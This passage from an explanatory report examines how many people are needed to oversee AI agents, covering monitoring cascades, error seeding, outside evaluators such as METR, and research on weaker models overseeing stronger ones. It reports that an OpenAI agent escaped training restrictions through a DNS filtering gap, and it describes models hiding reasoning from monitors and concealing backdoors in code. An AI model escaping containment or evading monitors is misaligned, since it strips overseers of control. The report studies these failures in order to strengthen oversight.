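An organization can also limit how much each reviewer handles, which makes a shortage of reviewers easier to see. European rules normally let airport screeners look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. If a reviewer can carefully check 20 code changes a day and a company's agents produce 1,000, the company needs 50 reviewers or has to decide which changes nobody will read.

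But a limit helps only if the extra work waits or goes to someone else. Suppose 60 changes arrive, three of them faulty. A reviewer who carefully reads 20 and catches 90% of the faults in them will catch 0.9 faults on average. If she rushes through all 60 and catches only 60%, she will catch 1.8. So the limit makes things worse if the company releases the other 40 changes unread.

Organizations can measure how much reviewers notice by planting errors. Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a gun or bomb to an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Software engineers have long used a similar method called error seeding. Suppose a company plants 50 faults in its code changes and the reviewers catch 40. Their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%. If they also found 20 real faults, there were probably about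 25 real ones, so they missed about five.

A company can estimate its reviewers' detection rate about as precisely with 50 planted faults in 10 million changes as with 50 in 10,000. Planting faults also makes them less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. But the estimate is right only if the planted faults are as hard to notice as the real ones, and an agent trying to hide something may produce faults that nobody thought to plant. Before the code goes into use, the company also has to remove every planted fault that reviewers missed.

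### METR's view from inside

METR has had more access to AI companies than most outsiders. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. METR then updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

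In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different claim on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers saw the company's internal report, including examples missing from the public version, but had no other inside information and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

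Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of safeguards or training. The main reason will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that a higher risk would have come to light. The unpublished examples also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

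METR's access then grew. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions.

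In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

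SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, though a bank can't send its supervisors away.

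METR's published criticism suggests that those ties haven't made it simply deferential. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can report a problem but can't order Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of its own governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

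### Company auditors and government institutes

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary agreement the six companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided which standards they should apply.

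If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the companies will have the same power over them that the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Assigning auditors at random would go further, but it requires a pool of qualified firms, and few organizations know how to audit an advanced AI model.

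Government institutes also test models. By their own counts, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in total. Anthropic notes that the British institute reported an incident during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which shows that outside testers can find misconduct the developer has not already reported. But these staff cover many models and companies, and much of their work does not involve monitoring agents in daily use.

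### How quickly can people stop an agent?

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions meant to keep it off the open internet during training. It reached a public chatbot by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the training process already penalized this kind of escape.

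OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run, according to an OpenAI incident report cited in Rein's *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

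OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

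According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the most advanced training has run without live internet access since the pause, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system had worked in September and the reviewer had given the order at once, the run would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape instead of nearly three hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem and getting a person to look at it, and Knight Capital's losses showed that software can do a lot of damage in minutes.

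A few people can halt a very large number of agents with a single order. Deciding whether to give that order takes more people, because reviewers have to understand what the agents are doing and whether stopping them would cause harm. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of many interacting agents may become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### Should governments hire more supervisors?

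Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aviation, finance and medical software. They recommend that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models themselves, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. In what they call a rough first attempt, they estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

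Cost is the weakest objection to hiring people to supervise AI. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, has a 2026 budget of about $440,000 per employee, based on its expected year-end headcount. At that rate, 300 supervisors would cost about $130 million a year. Stein and colleagues suggest funding AI audits partly through industry fees.

Finding qualified people is harder, because AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Wills thinks agencies can attract some of them by offering real power over important decisions. But the US federal government is losing expert staff while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which may make it harder for an agency to resist political pressure over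 a powerful company.

Governments also move slowly. In Caputo's example, changing one number, the US limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments. Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to more than 90% in a little over half that time. The supervisors Wills proposes could act without waiting for a new rule. They could also see what a developer's unreleased models can do and how the developer uses them internally, which a regulator that examines only finished products would miss.

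Caputo argues that oversight can take less work per decision if overseers evaluate a whole AI system and reuse the results. He is writing about courts that review government agencies' own use of AI, but supervisors of AI companies could save work in the same way, as long as the model and its tasks stayed much the same. Caputo therefore proposes rules on when a change to a model is large enough to require a new review. Supervisors would save less work if companies made such changes often.

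## Can AI do the checking so that the human part stays small?

AI can do most of the checking, and some of the largest developers already use it this way. But the human part stays small only if the share of cases that reach people falls about as fast as the total number of cases grows. People also have to test the AI monitors, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

In the usual proposal, AI monitors read everything that agents do. A monitor that uses little compute clears most of it and passes doubtful cases to a more thorough one, which clears most of those. The rest go to a few people, who settle them and check how well the monitors work. Stock market surveillance is similar, but an AI monitor can also evaluate conduct that no fixed rule describes.

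According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company monitors its internal agents with four automated layers before any human responds: detectors that read the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

An earlier version of the system created very little work for people. In five months it monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. One person could handle that volume, about seven alerts a day, if each took half an hour. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but matching their reports is a fairly easy test because employees see only a small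 part of what agents do.

### How many alerts reach a person?

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, and one action in 100,000 breaks a rule, which makes 100 violations. A cheap screening model reads every action. It flags 90% of the violations and, by mistake, one in every 1,000 harmless actions. A more expensive reviewing model then examines everything the screening model flagged, and passes on 90% of the violations and 1% of the false alarms. Each remaining case takes a person ten minutes, and people work eight hours a day. (All these numbers are invented.)

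| What reads the actions before people do | Cases for people per day | Violations among them | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 100 | about 208,000 |
| Screening model | 10,090 | 90 | 210 |
| Screening model, then reviewing model | 181 | 81 | 4 |

Four people can therefore do a job that would otherwise take more than 200,000, though 19 violations a day reach nobody.

If the agents take 1 billion actions a day instead and nothing else changes, people will receive 18,100 cases and the company will need 377 of them. Human work still grows in proportion to volume, a scaling exponent of 1, because

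human time = actions × alert rate × time per alert

The same four people would be enough only if the alert rate fell from 18 per million actions to 0.18. Eliminating false alarms wouldn't achieve this alone, because 1 billion actions a day would include 10,000 violations, and the 8,100 that reach people would keep 169 reviewers busy. The agents would have to break rules less often, or software would have to group violations with the same cause so that people could deal with each cause once.

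A more modest improvement would give an exponent between 0 and 1. If the alert rate halves each time volume grows tenfold, human work grows fivefold, an exponent of about 0.7. The company would then need about 94 people for 1 billion actions. An exponent of about 0.7 is within the range recorded for human oversight of companies and banks.

Alert rates vary widely. OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert for fewer than one session in 10,000, while the software that searched Anthropic's transcripts for serious incidents flagged about one in 50. A low rate may just mean the monitor isn't very sensitive.

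### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

The example assumes that monitors keep catching the same share of violations. That share may fall if agents become more capable than their monitors. A developer might still prefer an older, weaker monitor, having had more time to learn whether to trust it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much such a gap matters. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They had many models play against each other and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model received one rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H. The Guard's chance of winning is

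p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that a model needs some minimum general ability to play a game at all, and that above this minimum its skill rises in a straight line with general ability until it plays perfectly. In a simple counting game, the models roughly followed this pattern.

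The table shows the four games they used to represent oversight. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability and the overseers used the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
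| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behavior hidden in a program | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

More capable models were better at only some of what a Houdini has to do. In Backdoor Code, they won more often because more of their altered programs worked, but the changes that worked were no harder to notice. In Debate, stronger debaters did no better against a given judge, probably because each had an equally strong opponent to expose its mistakes. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start and in which extra ability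 helps the overseer more than the Houdini.

### Chains of overseers

Some developers hope to bridge a large gap in capability between the overseer and the model it oversees by working in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one until that model was trustworthy too, and the stronger model would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works falls with each added step, much as intent gets lost between layers of managers.

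Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on which side has the advantage at equal ability. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill to both sides, and the final model is 400 points ahead of the original overseer. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. In a chain of two 200-point steps, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time, so the chain does worse. If the overseer has a 600-point advantage at equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 76% of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 83% of the time.

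The results of Engels and colleagues are consistent with this. In the three games where overseers gained more from general ability, the best number of steps increased as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

Developers would also have to repeat the process with each new generation of models. If the process worked 90% of the time and a single failure meant losing control permanently, developers would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh generation.

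The percentages in the table are a poor guide to how well today's monitors work. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. The researchers tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps by assuming that the steps don't affect each other. The more lasting result is that extra ability helps the overseer in some tasks and the model being overseen in others.

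Later work suggests that a monitor's instructions can matter as much as its ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and found that they fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score. More capable models did not have detectably smaller gaps, although with only nine models, the test could detect only a strong relationship. Telling seven of the models what procedure to follow shrank their average gap by 61%. A 20-line program could reach the best possible score, so a simple program may be a better monitor than a more capable model when people know exactly what to look for.

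*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method, with a mathematical guarantee, for making agents more cautious while they work. It describes the method as complementary to studies of the capability gap.

### How much does a second checker add?

A developer can avoid the capability gap by using its best model to watch other copies of that model. But the monitor may then have the same blind spots as the agent. An obvious solution is to add a monitor from another developer.

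If two monitors each miss a share q of violations, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q(1 − q)

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, 1% of violations get past both. That share rises to 2.9% if the misses have a correlation of 0.21, and to 6% if the correlation is 0.56.

Both correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which AI judges chose the better of two answers. Ten judges, built from five small models with two styles of instruction each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would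 have.

More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found this pattern, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models. The second paper also found that models from one developer shared more errors than models from different developers. But using models from different developers may no longer help much at the frontier. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

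Adding weaker models increases the number of independent judgments but doesn't always improve decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. These judgments were also about the quality of answers, not misconduct.

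Shared errors are a problem for escalation too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialized decision models with general-purpose language models as graders. The language models repeated nearly all of the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence, even when they reasoned more, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other gained little. If the reviewing model in the example above shared more of the screening model's false alarms and cleared only 90% of them instead of 99%, 1,081 cases a day would reach people, and the company would need 23 people instead of four.

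### When monitors can't see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more when they can read this reasoning than when they see only the actions.

This advantage is shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

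One of these properties is that models have had to write down their working to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

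OpenAI acknowledged that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out. That report recommends that developers regularly publish a few standard measures so that outsiders can follow the trend.

The trend seems to be partly a side effect of making models better. A study by OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models can do more unwritten reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect more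 intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

A monitor with less information will miss more violations, raise more false alarms, or both. In the example, if the screening model flagged twice as many harmless actions and the reviewing model passed on twice the share of false alarms, the company would need ten people instead of four. Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, as OpenAI's do, but AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

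### What the computing costs

The computing power needed to read everything grows in proportion to how much the agents do. Developers can afford this if monitoring remains a small share of the total computing power.

The clearest published figures come from filters that screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons, a narrower job than monitoring agents. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that its filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced this to roughly 1%. It screens all traffic with filters that need little computing and sends only suspicious conversations to filters that need more.

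The same design could keep the cost of monitoring agents low. Suppose screening an action costs 5% as much as the agent's computing for that action, and reviewing a flagged action costs ten times as much as the agent's computing. If the screening model flags one action in 1,000, screening adds 5% to the computing bill and reviewing adds 1%. But if the screening model cost as much to run as the agent, monitoring would more than double the bill. Developers therefore have a financial reason to use a weak model for screening, the only step that covers every action. Any action the screening model fails to flag never reaches a better model.

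### Automated compliance

Regulation could become cheaper in a similar way. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI agents will be able to do much of the work that regulated companies now pay people to do. They could test models, watch for security incidents, write the required reports and correspond with regulators. The paper cites an estimate that regulatory tasks account for 1.34% of the average firm's labor costs. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm 2025) also discusses how AI could eliminate the cost of compliance.

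If compliance becomes cheap, governments can demand more of it without much harm to small companies. The institute's paper suggests writing laws that take effect only once a tool can automate compliance at an acceptable price. In its example, a law would restrict the export of models that could substantially help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would come into force when a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. The paper acknowledges that the dangerous models might arrive before the tool does. It adds that AI can't speed up a mandatory waiting period or guard a building, and that some tests need people.

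Companies that properly used an approved tool might also receive fewer inspections. The paper says regulators would first need to be confident that the tool works, and would have to deny this benefit to companies that fed it misleading information.

Gaining that confidence could be difficult. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on 299 models known to be dangerous, and the tool would have to identify every one. There may not be that many, and slightly different versions of one model would not count as independent tests. Fewer inspections would also mean fewer chances to discover that an approved tool was wrong. If most companies used the same tool, a single flaw could let dangerous models from all of them pass, and competing tools might share the flaw if their developers had built them on similar models.

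### Who checks the monitors?

People can't find out what monitors miss just by sampling the actions the monitors cleared. In the example, 19 of about 10 million cleared actions are violations. A random sample would need about 1.6 million actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Planting known violations works much better, as it does for human reviewers. If people plant 300 and the monitors catch 243, the detection rate is 81%, give or take about four percentage points. That margin is the same whether the agents take 10 million actions a day or 1 billion. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests of AI models. Staff found examples of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how many the monitor missed. They still treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because it may miss other cases.

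Someone also has to confirm that the monitors read everything. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outsiders examined how much of OpenAI's agent activity its monitors covered, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI was changing the system during the exercise and has since replaced the version that the findings describe.

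The human work of testing monitors therefore depends less on how much agents do than on how many kinds of violation are possible and how often the monitors change. A company that wanted 300 test cases for each of 50 kinds of violation would need 15,000 cases. At ten minutes each, one person could write them in a little over a year. Software could then run them on every new version of the monitor, but people would have to keep writing new cases as agents took on new tasks.
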